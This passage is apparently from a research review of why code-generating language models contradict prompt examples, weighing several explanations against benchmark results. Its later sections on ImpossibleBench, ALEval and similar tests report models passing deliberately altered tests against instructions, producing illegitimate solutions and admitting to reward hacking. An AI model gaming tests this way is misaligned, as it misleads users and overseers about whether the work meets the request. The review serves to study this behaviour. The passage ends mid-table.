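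The experiment supports the view less directly than SpecFix does. It measured how much each part of the prompt contributed, and found that the examples did contribute, but it rarely included an example that conflicted with a plausible reading of the words. Models this weak may also have failed to use the examples because they couldn't infer much from them. Still, newer models show a similar dependence on what they learned in training. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) found that models supplied with a programming language's formal rules did especially badly when those rules gave familiar symbols new meanings.

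### How often the usual reading wins

Jia and colleagues chose their three cases to illustrate a problem, so the cases are not evidence of how common it is. The 20 programs for the connections request aren't independent pieces of evidence either, since they all come from one model and one prompt. The researchers write that leading models often contradict the examples they are given, but they do not report the share of programs or descriptions for which this happened.

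The share of descriptions that SpecFix changed doesn't measure how often models fail to follow the examples. SpecFix also tries to rewrite a description when the generated programs merely behave differently from one another, and it keeps the original if no rewrite improves on it. The share therefore includes requests whose examples the model mostly followed and leaves out some whose examples it didn't.

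The pass rates allow a rough estimate of how often programs contradict the examples. A program that contradicts a correct example will normally fail the hidden tests too. With the original descriptions, the four models failed on 12 to 18% of HumanEval+ attempts and 21 to 24% of MBPP+ attempts, so contradictions are unlikely to be more frequent than that. Targeting example consistency alone raised pass@1 by 3.7 points on HumanEval+ and 1.9 on MBPP+, so a few percent of attempts probably contradicted an example in a way that better wording could fix. GPT-4's failure rate of 8 to 9% on the single example in CodeMind's prompts falls between these limits, although it includes ordinary programming errors.

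Bad examples account for little of this. Jia and colleagues found that five of the 542 descriptions in HumanEval+ and MBPP+ had examples that conflicted with the reference solution. Following the description over the example was often sensible in CodeMind's false-test experiment, but on these benchmarks doing so is nearly always a mistake.

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, measured a closely related failure in newer models. They sampled ten programs per task from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, and counted the tasks on which all ten behaved identically and were wrong. This happened on about 3% of HumanEval+ tasks, 10 to 16% of MBPP+ tasks and 18 to 32% of LiveCodeBench tasks. One MBPP task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs consistently returned the largest number of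 any kind, while the tests required the largest whole number.

These rates come from hidden tests, so they don't show how often the programs contradicted an example in the prompt. Many of the LiveCodeBench failures may reflect difficult problems. The MBPP+ prompts seem to have contained no examples. If so, the 10 to 16% rate on MBPP+ shows how firmly models keep to a usual reading when nothing contradicts it. The rate was much lower on HumanEval+, whose prompts contain examples.

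The researchers then repeated the experiment with deliberately vague descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's pass@1 fell by 35.7 points on the ambiguous version of MBPP+, but by only 5.0 points on the vague version of HumanEval+. Richter and Papadakis attribute the smaller drop partly to HumanEval's examples, which supplied some of the information missing from the descriptions. This counts against a strong form of the usual-reading view, in which models disregard examples whenever the words suggest something else. The comparison is imperfect because the two benchmarks contain different tasks and the vague descriptions come from different datasets. Claude may also have remembered some of HumanEval's solutions.

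GPT-4.1-mini did worse. Its rate of identical wrong programs on HumanEval+ rose from 3.0% to 11.0% when the descriptions became vague, even though the prompt still included the examples. The 11% is probably the closest available figure for how often a model settles on one wrong reading of a vague request despite having examples. It likely overstates how often the programs contradict the examples, because some may have reproduced every example and failed on a case the examples didn't cover.

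## The view that models try but cannot infer the rule

In the requests about repeated connections and the square pyramid, the words suggested one familiar rule and the example required another. In programming by example, the model is given only inputs with their correct outputs and has to write a program that produces them. Many contradictions remain, and a usual reading of the description can't explain them because there is no description. This suggests that a model sometimes contradicts an example because it could not work out the rule, even though it took the example into account.

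### Six models with only examples

In *The First Prompt Counts the Most!*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini and five open models with about seven billion parameters, all from 2023 and 2024. They used 172 tasks, 148 from HumanEval and 24 from Code Hunt, a game in which players reconstruct a secret function from its tests. The prompts left out the task descriptions and gave every function the name "Puzzle". Each contained a short instruction, the input and output types, and three, five, seven or ten randomly chosen examples.

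To score each program, the researchers first ran it on the shown examples alone, and it passed if its example consistency was 1. They then looked for inputs on which a passing program differed from the intended function. If they found any, they gave the model these new examples and asked it to revise the program, for up to five rounds.

The table shows pass@1 in percent. The last column gives the scores for the original prompts, with a description and human-written examples.

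| Model | Fits all 3 examples | Fits all 10 examples | Reaches the intended function, starting from 10 examples | Original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 31 | 27 | 16 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 18 | 14 | 10 | 65 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 13 | 8 | 3 | 47 |
| Gemma 7B | 11 | 6 | 3 | 29 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 10 | 7 | 3 | 33 |
| Llama-2 7B | 9 | 5 | 0 | 19 |

When given only three examples, GPT-4o-mini wrote a program that failed at least one of them 69% of the time. Poor programming can't be the main cause, since the model solved 84% of the tasks from the original prompts, though it may have memorized some of the solutions.

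In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini did better when researchers added a vague hint to the examples. The hint was a set of keywords that gave the general direction of the task but no details, such as "Arithmetic Operation" for a function that adds 17. With five attempts per task, the model reached the intended function 26% of the time from examples alone, 45% with keywords and 88% with a full description. The keywords narrow the possible rules without stating the right one, so one would expect them to help if the difficulty was finding the rule.

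Fu and colleagues found a few tasks that models solved from examples but not from descriptions, mostly because the descriptions were confusing and the relationships between the numbers were simple.

### Two wrong answers to x + 17

One task shows three examples: 17 gives 34, 35 gives 52, and −21 gives −4. The rule is x + 17.

CodeLlama wrote a program that returns the remainder when x² − 10 is divided by 100. It returns 79, 15 and 31 for the three example inputs, failing every example. Llama-2 wrote a program with one "if" statement per example that returns 0 for every other input. This program has an example consistency of 1, but it returns 0 instead of 18 for an input of 1.

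Llama-2's program is a clear example of input matching. Fu and colleagues searched the generated code for this pattern and found it in all six models' output, most often in Llama-2's and much less often in DeepSeek-Coder's and Gemma's. This pattern helps explain why CodeLlama, which had extra training on code, did hardly better than Llama-2 in the first stage. When a general rule was necessary, CodeLlama reached the intended function about 12% of the time with ten attempts per task, compared with about 3% for Llama-2.

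CodeLlama's formula is harder to interpret. Fu and colleagues describe such programs as failed attempts to deduce the relationship between the inputs and outputs, which is plausible because the prompt contained no other rule to follow. But the formula has so little to do with the numbers that the model could also have been guessing at what a short arithmetic puzzle usually looks like.

### Why ten examples are harder to fit than three

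All six models fitted the shown examples less often as the number of examples grew. More examples contain more information about the rule, but they are also a stricter test because a program has to match all of them. If a wrong program gives the right output on a random input with probability q, and the inputs are independent, it fits n examples with probability qⁿ. For a function that returns true or false, a program that is right half the time fits three examples 12.5% of the time and ten examples about 0.1% of the time.

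GPT-4o-mini's scores suggest that the stricter test accounts for most of the decline. The model reached the intended function 16% of the time whether it started from three examples or ten. The share of its programs that fitted the examples but never led to the right function fell from 15% with three examples to 11% with ten. The extra examples mainly ruled out programs that fitted by chance, and made the rule neither harder nor noticeably easier to find.

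Which examples the prompt contains can matter more than how many. Fu and colleagues illustrate their method with a function that checks whether the third of three numbers is the sum of the first two. The first examples are (1, 2, 3), which gives true, and (10, 5, 2) and (5, 2, 3), which give false. These also fit a check that the numbers are increasing, that the first two add up to at most the third, or that the first number is 1. Adding (1, 2, 5), which gives false, rules out all three alternatives. In the main experiment, including a particular example usually changed the score little, but about ten examples each changed it by more than 40 points.

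### Why later examples rarely helped

In the second stage, the researchers supplied this kind of informative example by choosing inputs on which the model's program was wrong. These examples hardly helped. For some models, over 95% of successes came in the first round. For most of the open models, the later rounds added no more than ten successes in 860 runs. GPT-4o-mini did a little better, but about 90% of its successes still came within the first two rounds.

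The scoring is part of the reason. A run ended as soon as a program contradicted any example, old or new, and this was the most common way to fail. The tasks that reached a second round were also harder on average, because the models had already solved the easy ones.

The models' revisions were poor as well. Fu and colleagues report that many revised programs either no longer accounted for the earlier examples or just added special cases for the new ones. A special case makes the program fit the new example without bringing it closer to the rule, so the program fails again in the next round. The researchers suggest restarting the conversation after a certain number of rounds, with a new first prompt that recombines some of the earlier ones. This would at least remove the model's earlier wrong programs from the conversation.

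### Training a model to infer programs

Fu and colleagues suggest that models struggle partly because examples without descriptions are rare in training data. Li and Ellis (2024), in *Is Programming by Example Solved by LLMs?*, created such data. They started with a small set of tasks and had a language model write similar programs and inputs. They ran the programs to get the correct outputs, then trained DeepSeek-Coder to predict each program from its inputs and outputs.

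They did this for lists of numbers, text editing and simple line drawings. In one list task, [4, 2, 8] gives [2, 0, 6] and [9, 9, 9, 9] gives [0, 0, 0, 0], because the program subtracts the smallest number from every item. Models without the extra training did poorly. The trained models outperformed GPT-4 and solved 90% of the drawing tasks. In text editing, the larger trained model reached 82%, compared with 33% for FlashFill, the feature in Microsoft Excel that fills in a column from a few examples.

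However, the trained model almost never wrote a correct program on its first try. It needed tens or hundreds of attempts per task, and the researchers discarded every program that contradicted the examples. So the high scores mean that a correct program appeared often enough for an automatic check to find it, not that the model usually respected the examples.

The scores also depended on how closely the test tasks resembled the training tasks. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on tasks like those in PROSE, a difficult text-editing benchmark, solved 76% of the PROSE test problems, while the same kind of model trained on an easier benchmark solved 59%. Adding the second model's own successful programs to its training data recovered about ten points of the difference. In the drawing tasks, the same method roughly tripled the number of long programs the model could find, but it didn't help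 with drawings very unlike those the model could already produce. The models seem to have learned to recognise certain families of rules and to have limited ability to infer others.

Li and Ellis also tested whether the trained model was guessing common programs without using the examples. If so, it should have needed the fewest attempts on tasks whose solutions were common in the training data. But neither how common a solution was nor its length predicted the number of attempts well. The best predictor was the probability the model assigned to the solution after seeing the examples. This is almost true by definition, because a model needs fewer attempts to produce a program it assigns a high probability. The failure of the other two predictors is better evidence that the examples mattered.

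### Two mistakes with tables

Wrong inferences can be reasonable. Zhang and Park (2025), in *PBE Meets LLM*, asked GPT-4o to write functions that rearrange tables, given one example of a table before and after the change. On new tables, its first attempts produced output that was 79.7% correct on average. This score is more lenient than pass@1 because a partly correct row gets partial credit. Two older programs that search through a fixed list of table operations scored 57.1% and 47.3%. Running the better of these first, then giving GPT-4o several tries where that program failed, raised the score to 86.3%.

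In one task, four input rows each contain the same item code, a number (1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn) and an amount. The output is a single row with the code and the four amounts. GPT-4o treated the numbers as positions in the new row, which fits the example. The program crashed on the test table, where the numbers were 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9. GPT-4o had guessed wrong about an ambiguous request rather than contradicted the example. However, the researchers' basic prompt also included the test table's inputs, so the gaps in the numbering were probably visible to the model.

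The other task was to extract years from a list of dates. The example turned "6-Nov-62" into 1962 and "21-May-00" into 2000. On the test table, GPT-4o's function turned "2-Dec-65" into 2065. Zhang and Park attribute this to a lack of common sense, since the dates are years of death. But the function almost certainly failed the example in its own prompt too, returning 2062 for "6-Nov-62", because any single cut-off that puts 65 in the 2000s also puts 62 there. Python's standard date parser has such a cut-off and reads every two-digit year up to 68 as 20xx. If GPT-4o relied on that parser, it failed because it used familiar code, not because the rule was hard to infer, and this failure belongs with the usual readings in the previous section.

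### Scores for reasoning models

Models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer are much better at inferring programs, so the scores from Fu and colleagues don't show what current models can do. In *CodeARC*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models ten examples for each of 1,114 hidden Python functions. The models could request outputs for further inputs, up to 30 examples in total, and twice submit a program to a tool that searched for mistakes. When the function names were uninformative, GPT-4o-mini inferred 18.5% of the functions and o3-mini, an early reasoning model, inferred 52.7%.

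Wei and colleagues also checked o3-mini's first program for each task. It fitted all ten original examples on 67.6% of the tasks but was correct on only 38.9%, so more than two-fifths of the programs that fitted all ten examples were wrong on other inputs.

Naik, Prakam and colleagues (2025) designed *PBEBench* so that no model could have memorised its tasks. A computer generated random strings and changed them with a sequence of two to five replacement rules, such as "replace every c with wa". The model received five strings before and after the changes and had to write a sequence of rules that produced the outputs. Any sequence that did so counted as correct, so the score is the share of tasks with an example consistency of 1. Each rule could replace at most three characters, which left little room for input matching.

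GPT-5 solved 72.4% of these tasks and failed at least one of five short examples on each of the others. It was among the best models available in 2025, though newer models have since overtaken it. Qwen3-32B solved 41.9% with reasoning turned on and 1.8% with it off. Open models without reasoning all scored below 5%.

A variant of the benchmark separates finding the rules from applying them by giving the model the correct rules in the wrong order, so that it only has to rearrange them. GPT-5 succeeded at this 99.7% of the time. It could evidently keep track of what the rules did to each string, so most of its failures on the main task probably came from not finding suitable rules. With sequences of up to 30 rules and 50 examples, success on the hardest tasks fell below 5%, even with far more computation. Adding examples without lengthening the sequence reduced success only slightly, much less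 than lengthening the sequence did.

### One rule or two

Harder tasks usually differ from easier ones in several ways. *When Is Program Structure Required?* (Du, 2026) avoids this problem by using pairs of prompts that differ in a single example. Both prompts in a pair contain six examples generated by the same two replacement rules. In one prompt, a single simpler rule also explains all six examples, while in the other, the changed example makes two rules necessary.

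One pair of prompts is based on two rules applied in order, "replace ex with azw" and then "replace wa with y". They turn dzexa into dzazwa and then into dzazy. The single rule "replace exa with azy" gives the same result. This shortcut still works if the prompt adds an example in which iiiexa becomes iiiazy. It fails if the added example instead turns wbawex into wbayzw, because wbawex does not contain exa. The two added examples have the same lengths and need the same number of edits. Du checked every possible single rule by computer to confirm that none fitted the harder prompts.

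Qwen3-8B wrote a program that fitted all six examples for 67 of 120 easier prompts but only 12 of 120 harder ones. It never solved the harder prompt in a pair without also solving the easier one. Another small reasoning model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, solved 52 of the easier prompts and 15 of the harder ones.

This is the most direct evidence that models fail the examples because the rule is hard to infer, since the model, the format, the number of examples and the original rules all stayed the same. However, some of the failures may not be programs that contradicted the examples. Du also counted a run as a failure if it ended without a valid program. The models could write at most 8,192 tokens, or pieces of text, and they may have reached that limit more often on harder prompts.

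### When the description narrows the choice

Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, describe what an ideal reasoner would do with examples. It starts with a prior p⁰(f), the probability it gives each program f before seeing the examples. After seeing a set of examples D, its probabilities are

p(f | D) ∝ p⁰(f) if f reproduces every example in D, and 0 otherwise.

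Such a reasoner never contradicts an example. A language model can do so because it gives almost no probability to any program that fits the examples, and would have to search for a long time to find one. This is a failure to infer the rule. A model may also give most of the probability to a program that doesn't fit even though one that fits is easily found, which looks more like keeping to a usual reading.

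Chan and Cotterell tested six small open models on CodeARC. Their method samples many programs, discards those that contradict the examples, and requests the output for the input that best separates the rest. This raised accuracy by up to 22 points over letting the model choose its own inputs, but the best result was only 41.5%. They attribute much of the remaining gap to the models' limited ability to propose programs that match the shown examples. This is a failure to infer the rule, and filtering cannot correct it if the right program is never sampled.

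The same explanation works fairly well for the pyramid request, where a model has to get from the number 33 to the slant height. It works badly for the connections request, where a model only had to use the example to choose between keeping one copy and deleting every copy, and for the encoding request, where DeepSeek-V3 sometimes wrote the right program without help.

Liang and colleagues ran a control to check that models could write the rules when told them in words. A model that can do this could still have trouble inferring a rule from examples, as GPT-4o-mini did on many HumanEval tasks. But that explanation is convincing only if the inference is hard, and choosing between two obvious programs is much easier than finding x + 17 among all possible functions. In Fu and colleagues' tests with three random examples and five attempts, GPT-4o-mini fitted all the examples 49% of the time without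 a description and 92% of the time with one. Failure rates from programming by example therefore don't apply to ordinary requests, where the model has far fewer rules to choose from.

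## The view that models follow examples too closely

Sometimes a model should not reproduce an example. HumanEval's task 47 asks for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and its docstring contains two examples:

- [3, 1, 2, 4, 5] gives 3.
- [−10, 4, 6, 1000, 10, 20] gives 15.0.

The second example is wrong. The numbers in order are −10, 4, 6, 10, 20 and 1000. The median of an even-sized list is the mean of the two middle numbers, here 6 and 10, so the answer is 8. Whoever wrote the example seems to have averaged the fourth and fifth numbers instead. HumanEval's reference solution returns 8.0, and one of its scoring tests requires 8.0 for the same list.

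A correct program therefore has an example consistency of 1/2, and any program that scores 1 will fail. A program could score 1 by making the same mistake as the example's author and averaging the numbers one place too far along. It would still return 3 for the first list, because the mistake affects only even-sized lists. But it would crash on [6, 5], another of the scoring inputs, because there is no third number to average.

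Mistakes like this are rare. Jia and colleagues found five conflicting descriptions among 542, or less than 1%. But they show how a model could fail by relying too much on its examples, and some researchers have set up this failure on purpose, either by forbidding models to use the tests in the prompt or by making a test contradict the description.

### Tests that the model may not use

Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025), in *Artificial or Just Artful?*, used the 148 hardest tasks in BigCodeBench, a set of practical Python problems that often require several software libraries. The tasks have 854 tests between them. Each model attempted every task with five different prompts:

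- the description alone
- the description and all of the task's tests
- the description and all of the tests, with the instruction "You must NOT use them to write your code"
- the description and about half of the tests
- the description and about half of the tests, with the same instruction

All four prompts with tests also stated that the tests would be used to evaluate the program. The table shows pass@1 in percent, with averages calculated from the published scores.

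| Model | No tests | All tests | All tests, use forbidden | Half the tests | Half the tests, use forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 24.3 | 50.7 | 50.0 | 41.2 | 40.5 |
| Phi-4 | 23.6 | 54.7 | 56.8 | 42.6 | 39.9 |
| OpenCoder 8B | 17.6 | 37.8 | 38.5 | 29.7 | 31.1 |
| Ministral 8B | 15.5 | 37.2 | 37.8 | 29.1 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 24.4 | 49.2 | 52.4 | 39.5 | 37.8 |
| Average | 21.1 | 45.9 | 47.1 | 36.4 | 35.3 |

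Showing all the tests more than doubled the average score, and forbidding their use barely changed it. With the ban, the average rose by about one point when the prompt contained all the tests and fell by about one point when it contained half. These changes are small, since a single task is worth 0.7 points.

The researchers scored every program on all of the task's tests, including the ones in the prompt. When the prompt contained all of them, a model could in principle have passed by input matching. The average still rose by 15 points when the prompt contained only half the tests, which is better evidence because those programs also had to pass tests the model had not seen.

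Ben Sghaier and colleagues conclude that models routinely override explicit prohibitions. That follows only if an obedient model would have scored about as low as a model with no tests, which is a strange standard. One task is to extract data from "a given URL or local file". Without tests, all the models wrote programs that expected a local file as an ordinary path, such as /home/user/data. The tests use addresses that begin with "file://", and models given the tests wrote programs for that format. A human programmer who had read the tests could hardly forget the format, and it isn't clear how to obey an instruction to ignore them, short of deliberately writing a program that fails. The instruction could also be read as a ban on copying the tests into the code. The researchers wanted to know whether models exploit information that they have been told not to use, and write that they did not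 set out to judge whether models behave properly when someone supplies tests and asks them to ignore them.

Some models reacted to the ban. Ministral's programs differed from its no-test programs by about 41 lines on average when the prompt included all the tests, but by only 18 when it also included the ban. Phi-4 showed a similar drop, while GPT-5-nano's programs barely changed. The researchers interpret the drop as a sign that Ministral and Phi-4 were following the instruction. However, the number of non-comment lines in Ministral's programs fell only from 28.4 to 26.7, so much of the difference was probably in comments and blank lines. The programs also passed just as many tests with the ban as without it.

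It is also debatable whether this counts as following examples *too* closely. The researchers read the programs for more than 30 tasks and found that models mostly used the tests to fill in details that the description left open, such as the exact wording of an error message. The same behaviour looked like good use of examples in CodeMind's ClassEval experiment, and it is a fault here only because of the ban.

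In a few cases, adding tests to the prompt caused a model to fail. One task requires the program to raise an error if its data is missing. OpenCoder solved it with half the tests in the prompt. The full set included a test whose data was an empty dictionary, and after seeing it, OpenCoder wrote a program that substituted an empty dictionary for missing data. The program failed because it never raised the error. Compared with having no tests in the prompt, having all of them led each model to pass far more individual tests that it had failed (between 213 and 230) than to fail tests that it had passed (between 32 and 49).

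### Programs that pass the shown examples and nothing more

A model may also treat a few examples as if they covered every input. In *A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes* (2024), Chen, Yu and colleagues looked for this among the errors GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B made on 2,268 Python and Java tasks from multilingual versions of HumanEval and MBPP. The prompts contained a description, a function signature and examples.

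The researchers collected the programs that reproduced the shown examples but failed other tests. They traced the values of the variables through each program to work out why. To check a diagnosis, they either added more examples to the prompt or told the model to consider other valid inputs. They accepted the diagnosis if the model then wrote a program that passed every test.

They attributed 21.26% of the mistakes to poor examples and another 4.86% to edge cases that the examples may have led the model to overlook. In one edge case, GPT-4's program failed when the input was null rather than a list. Adding the sentence "You must consider all possible cases" to the prompt fixed the problem.

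The two figures add up to about a quarter of the mistakes, but that overestimates how often models follow examples too closely. The first category includes formatting errors that occurred because the prompt had too few examples to show the required format. A program can also pass the shown examples and fail other tests because the model implemented its default reading of the task, which the examples didn't rule out. Adding examples would repair the program whether the model had followed the examples too closely or used its default reading. Removing them would be more informative, since the program should change only if it depended on them.

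The repairs the model made when told only to think about other inputs give more support to this view. The description and examples stayed the same, so the model already had what it needed to write a more general program. But the original failures could also come from ordinary carelessness about edge cases, which programmers show even without examples to distract them.

The same study contains a clear case of the opposite failure. One HumanEval task is to remove all elements that occur more than once from a list, and it includes an example in which [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] gives [1, 3, 4]. The function is named "remove_duplicates", and GPT-4 wrote a program that kept one copy of each element, which would return [1, 2, 3, 4] for the example. When the researchers gave the function a longer name that spelled out the task, GPT-4 solved it. The description and the example had agreed, but GPT-4 followed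 the familiar name instead. Chen, Yu and colleagues attributed 4.44% of the mistakes to misleading function signatures and 56.19%, by far the largest share, to misleading wording in the description.

### When a test contradicts the description

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests of existing benchmarks so that any program that follows the description fails a test. One task is to count the whole numbers in a range that have as many even digits as odd digits and are divisible by k. Between 10 and 20, with k = 3, only 12 and 18 qualify, so the answer is 2, but the altered test requires 3.

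The researchers made two versions of each task. In the "one-off" version, they changed one expected output, as in the counting task. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the original test and added a copy with a different output, so the tests also contradicted each other.

They did this for 103 hard LiveCodeBench problems and for 349 tasks from SWE-bench, in which a model must fix a reported problem in an existing software project. The models could see the tests and submit several times, and they received a report of the failed tests after each attempt. In the main prompts, Zhong and colleagues told the model to implement the description, and to stop and explain the problem if a test was inconsistent with it. They call the share of altered tasks that a model passes its cheating rate, so a model that followed the instructions would have a rate of 0%.

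The table shows GPT-5's rates in percent. A dash means that the researchers reported no figure for that combination.

| Altered tasks | Looser prompt | Strict prompt | Strict prompt, with the option to hand over to a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, one-off | – | 2.9 | – |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | 92 | 1 | – |
| SWE-bench, one-off | – | 76 | – |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | 66 | 54 | 9 |

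With the strict prompt, GPT-5 almost always prioritized the description on LiveCodeBench but usually didn't on SWE-bench. The SWE-bench tasks involved many files and the model had tools, whereas the LiveCodeBench problems required a single function and no tools. Difficulty doesn't seem to explain the difference, because models passed the altered tests on SWE-bench more often when the original task was easy.

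Contest problems are also described precisely, and anyone can count 12 and 18. Reports of software problems are often vague, so an altered test may require something that the report leaves open. The researchers discarded altered SWE-bench tests that the project's original fix could pass. This ensures that the altered test conflicts with the fix, but not that it conflicts with the written report. Some of the 76% may therefore come from cases where the model reasonably took the test as additional information about what the user wanted. GPT-5's lower rate on the conflicting version fits this explanation, since two tests that contradict each other are harder to mistake for a requirement.

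This can't explain the results for the looser prompts on LiveCodeBench, which are the best evidence for the view that models follow tests too closely. The researchers tried four wordings on tasks whose tests conflicted with the description. The loosest told the model to implement the description "and pass all tests", which is impossible, so the model had to break one instruction. The next wording left out the demand to pass all tests. GPT-5 and o3, an earlier reasoning model from OpenAI, still passed more than 85% of the altered tasks with either wording, so they usually followed the tests over the description when the prompt gave neither priority.

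The strictest wording lowered GPT-5's rate to 1% and o3's to 33%. On the unaltered problems, scores did not differ significantly among the four wordings. GPT-5 could therefore put the description first without measurably lowering its scores on those problems, and whether it did so depended on a sentence or two in the prompt. This suggests that GPT-5, at least, does not have a fixed tendency to follow tests. Changing the wording had a much smaller effect on SWE-bench, where Claude Opus 4.1's rate on the conflicting tasks was 50% with the strict prompt and 55% with a looser one.

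These rates are not directly comparable with example consistency in ordinary requests, because the models in this experiment received feedback after each submission that something was still failing. A model that writes a single program gets no such feedback. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, allowing several submissions raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. In CodeMind's false-test experiment, where each model wrote a single program, GPT-4 mostly followed the description.

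Hiding the tests reduced the SWE-bench rates to nearly zero, but it also lowered the models' scores on the unaltered tasks. The tests evidently contained information the models needed, as they did in BigCodeBench.

### Scores for models released in 2026

*ImpossibleBench* found that stronger models generally passed more of the altered SWE-bench tasks, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 passed fewer than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Results for newer models vary even more. *ALEval* (2026), a forum post, reran the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks with up to five attempts per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 92.2% of them, GPT-5.4 80.6% and GLM 5.1 75.7%. Grok 4.20 passed 4.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 3.9% and Qwen 3.6 Plus 1.9%.

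After each pass, the model was asked whether it had "reward hacked", meaning it got a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 answered yes every time. The post suggests that they were confused about the task rather than trying to deceive anyone. The answers fit that explanation, but would also fit a model that knowingly departed from the description and saw no reason to hide it. Given how much the wording mattered for GPT-5, the gap between the two groups of models may mostly reflect how each interpreted one particular prompt.

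Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs its own test with impossible coding problems. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, that model produced an illegitimate solution to 37.5% of the problems, or 20.0% when instructed not to. Claude Opus 4.6's rates were 45.0% and 37.5%. Opus 4.6's rate in *ALEval* was 3.9%, so a single score is weak evidence of a model's general tendency.

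Rates also change quickly from one version of a model to the next. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) looked for unearned passes on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. It found violations on 73% of the tasks it checked for Claude Fable 5 but 11% for Fable 5.1, and on 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol but none for GPT-6 Astra. These tasks have no tests designed to contradict the description, so the figures measure a broader kind of misconduct than following a test over a description. *CheatBench* (2026), which covers ten categories of work including mathematics and office tasks, still found that current models were highly prone to cheating.

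### Which part should win

Anyone who calls a program too faithful to an example assumes that something else in the request should have taken priority. The prompt in *ImpossibleBench* included a rule for what takes priority, but most requests don't.

The case for following the example is that people usually get examples right but often write ambiguous descriptions. Examples are also easier to check than descriptions. An apparent conflict between the two is often a misreading of the description. In the request about repeated connections, for instance, the description has two possible meanings, and the example shows which one is intended.

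The argument for following the description over the examples is that it applies to every input, while each example covers only one. A description also usually keeps its meaning despite a small slip in wording, whereas one arithmetic slip makes an example wrong. Examples can also go out of date. When a user asks for a change to a program's behaviour, existing tests may still require the old behaviour, in which case the description is the better guide to what the user wants.

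A small change to Chan and Cotterell's formula for an ideal reasoner shows when each side should prevail. Their formula gives a probability of zero to any program that contradicts an example, which assumes that examples are never wrong. Suppose instead that each example has a small chance ε of being wrong. For a program f that reproduces a of the examples and contradicts b of them, a rough version is

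p(f | D) ∝ p⁰(f) × (1 − ε)^a × ε^b,

where p⁰(f) is now the probability of the program given the description alone. The rate of faulty descriptions that Jia and colleagues found suggests setting ε at about 0.01. Each contradicted example then costs a program a factor of 0.99 / 0.01 = 99 relative to a program that reproduces it. To win despite contradicting one example, a program has to be at least 99 times as likely as its rival on the words alone. The true threshold is higher, because a faulty example could contain many different wrong outputs and not just the one that appears.

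The correct program for the median easily clears this threshold. "Median" has a standard definition, and hardly anyone would use the word for the mean of the fourth and fifth numbers out of six. For the repeated connections, keeping one copy may be the more common meaning, but it is nowhere near 99 times as common as deleting every copy, so the model should follow the example. It should probably follow the example for the pyramid too, since people sometimes call a slant height the height. For CodeMind's false outputs, such as a large negative number for a positive count, the correct program clears the threshold, as it does for the median.

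If any reasonable reading of the description produces the example's output, the model should adopt that reading. Otherwise, the example is probably a mistake. A model would get the median wrong if it always followed the examples, and the connections wrong if it always kept its first reading of the description.

The right value of ε also depends on where the example comes from. Benchmark authors have usually checked their examples, and other researchers have corrected many of the errors they missed. Examples typed in a hurry deserve less trust, as do tests written before a project's requirements changed. Models often can't distinguish these cases.

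That is a reason for the model to stop and report the conflict. The user can usually resolve it in a few words, whereas a model that silently chooses between the example and the description leaves the faulty example or misleading sentence in place for the next person. Zhong and colleagues tested a simple form of this by letting models end the task and flag it for a human. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Scores on the unaltered tasks dropped slightly, because a model that can stop sometimes stops when nothing is wrong.

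Stopping to ask also means the user has to come back and answer, which makes little sense when the evidence strongly favors one interpretation, as it does when the question is what a median is. In such cases the model can write the program that the evidence supports and add a comment about the conflict, for example that the docstring's second example should give 8.0. A benchmark scored by pass@1 gives no credit for the comment, since it only checks what the program returns.

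## Whether models that can write a rule will take it from examples

When a program contradicts an example, the model may have been unable to write the right program, been unable to work out which program was right, or kept to another reading of the description. The request about repeated connections comes close to separating these explanations, because DeepSeek-V3 wrote 20 wrong programs before SpecFix added the rule to the description and 20 right ones after. But that request was hand-picked, and Liang and colleagues made the same comparison in an experiment. They gave models descriptions that allow two rules, showed them examples of one rule or the other, and checked separately whether the models could write each rule when told it in words.

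### One description, two rules

Liang and colleagues wrote 20 underspecified descriptions and chose two valid rules for each, A and B. One description concerns the position of the largest number in a list, and leaves open what to do when that number appears more than once. Rule A returns its first position and rule B its last. With some made-up lists, and counting positions from zero, the examples would look like this:

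| Shown input | Output under rule A | Output under rule B |
|---|---|---|
| [4, 9, 2, 9] | 1 | 3 |
| [7, 7, 1] | 0 | 1 |
| [5, 8, 8, 8, 3] | 1 | 3 |

The model receives the description and three inputs with their outputs, which come either all from rule A or all from rule B. The two prompts are identical except for the outputs. Because the rules disagree on all three inputs, any one example rules out the other reading.

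The two programs are about equally hard to write. A loop that tracks the position of the largest number so far returns the first position if it updates on "greater than" and the last if it updates on "greater than or equal to". But the first position is the more familiar answer, and Python's standard method for finding an item in a list returns the first match.

Each description came with six sets of inputs, for a total of 120 instances. The researchers scored every program on inputs not shown in the prompt and counted it as following a rule only if it got all of them right, so a program that only recognized the inputs in the prompt would fail.

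A model switches rules on an instance if it writes a program that follows rule A when given examples of A, and one that follows rule B when given examples of B. A model that ignored the outputs would tend to write the same program both times. That program could follow at most one of the rules, so the model's switching rate would be close to zero. In the control, the prompt stated the rule in words instead of showing it through examples.

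### Results for five models

The table shows how often each model's program followed the intended rule, in percent, averaged over three runs of the experiment.

| Model | Examples of A | Examples of B | A in words | B in words | Switching rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
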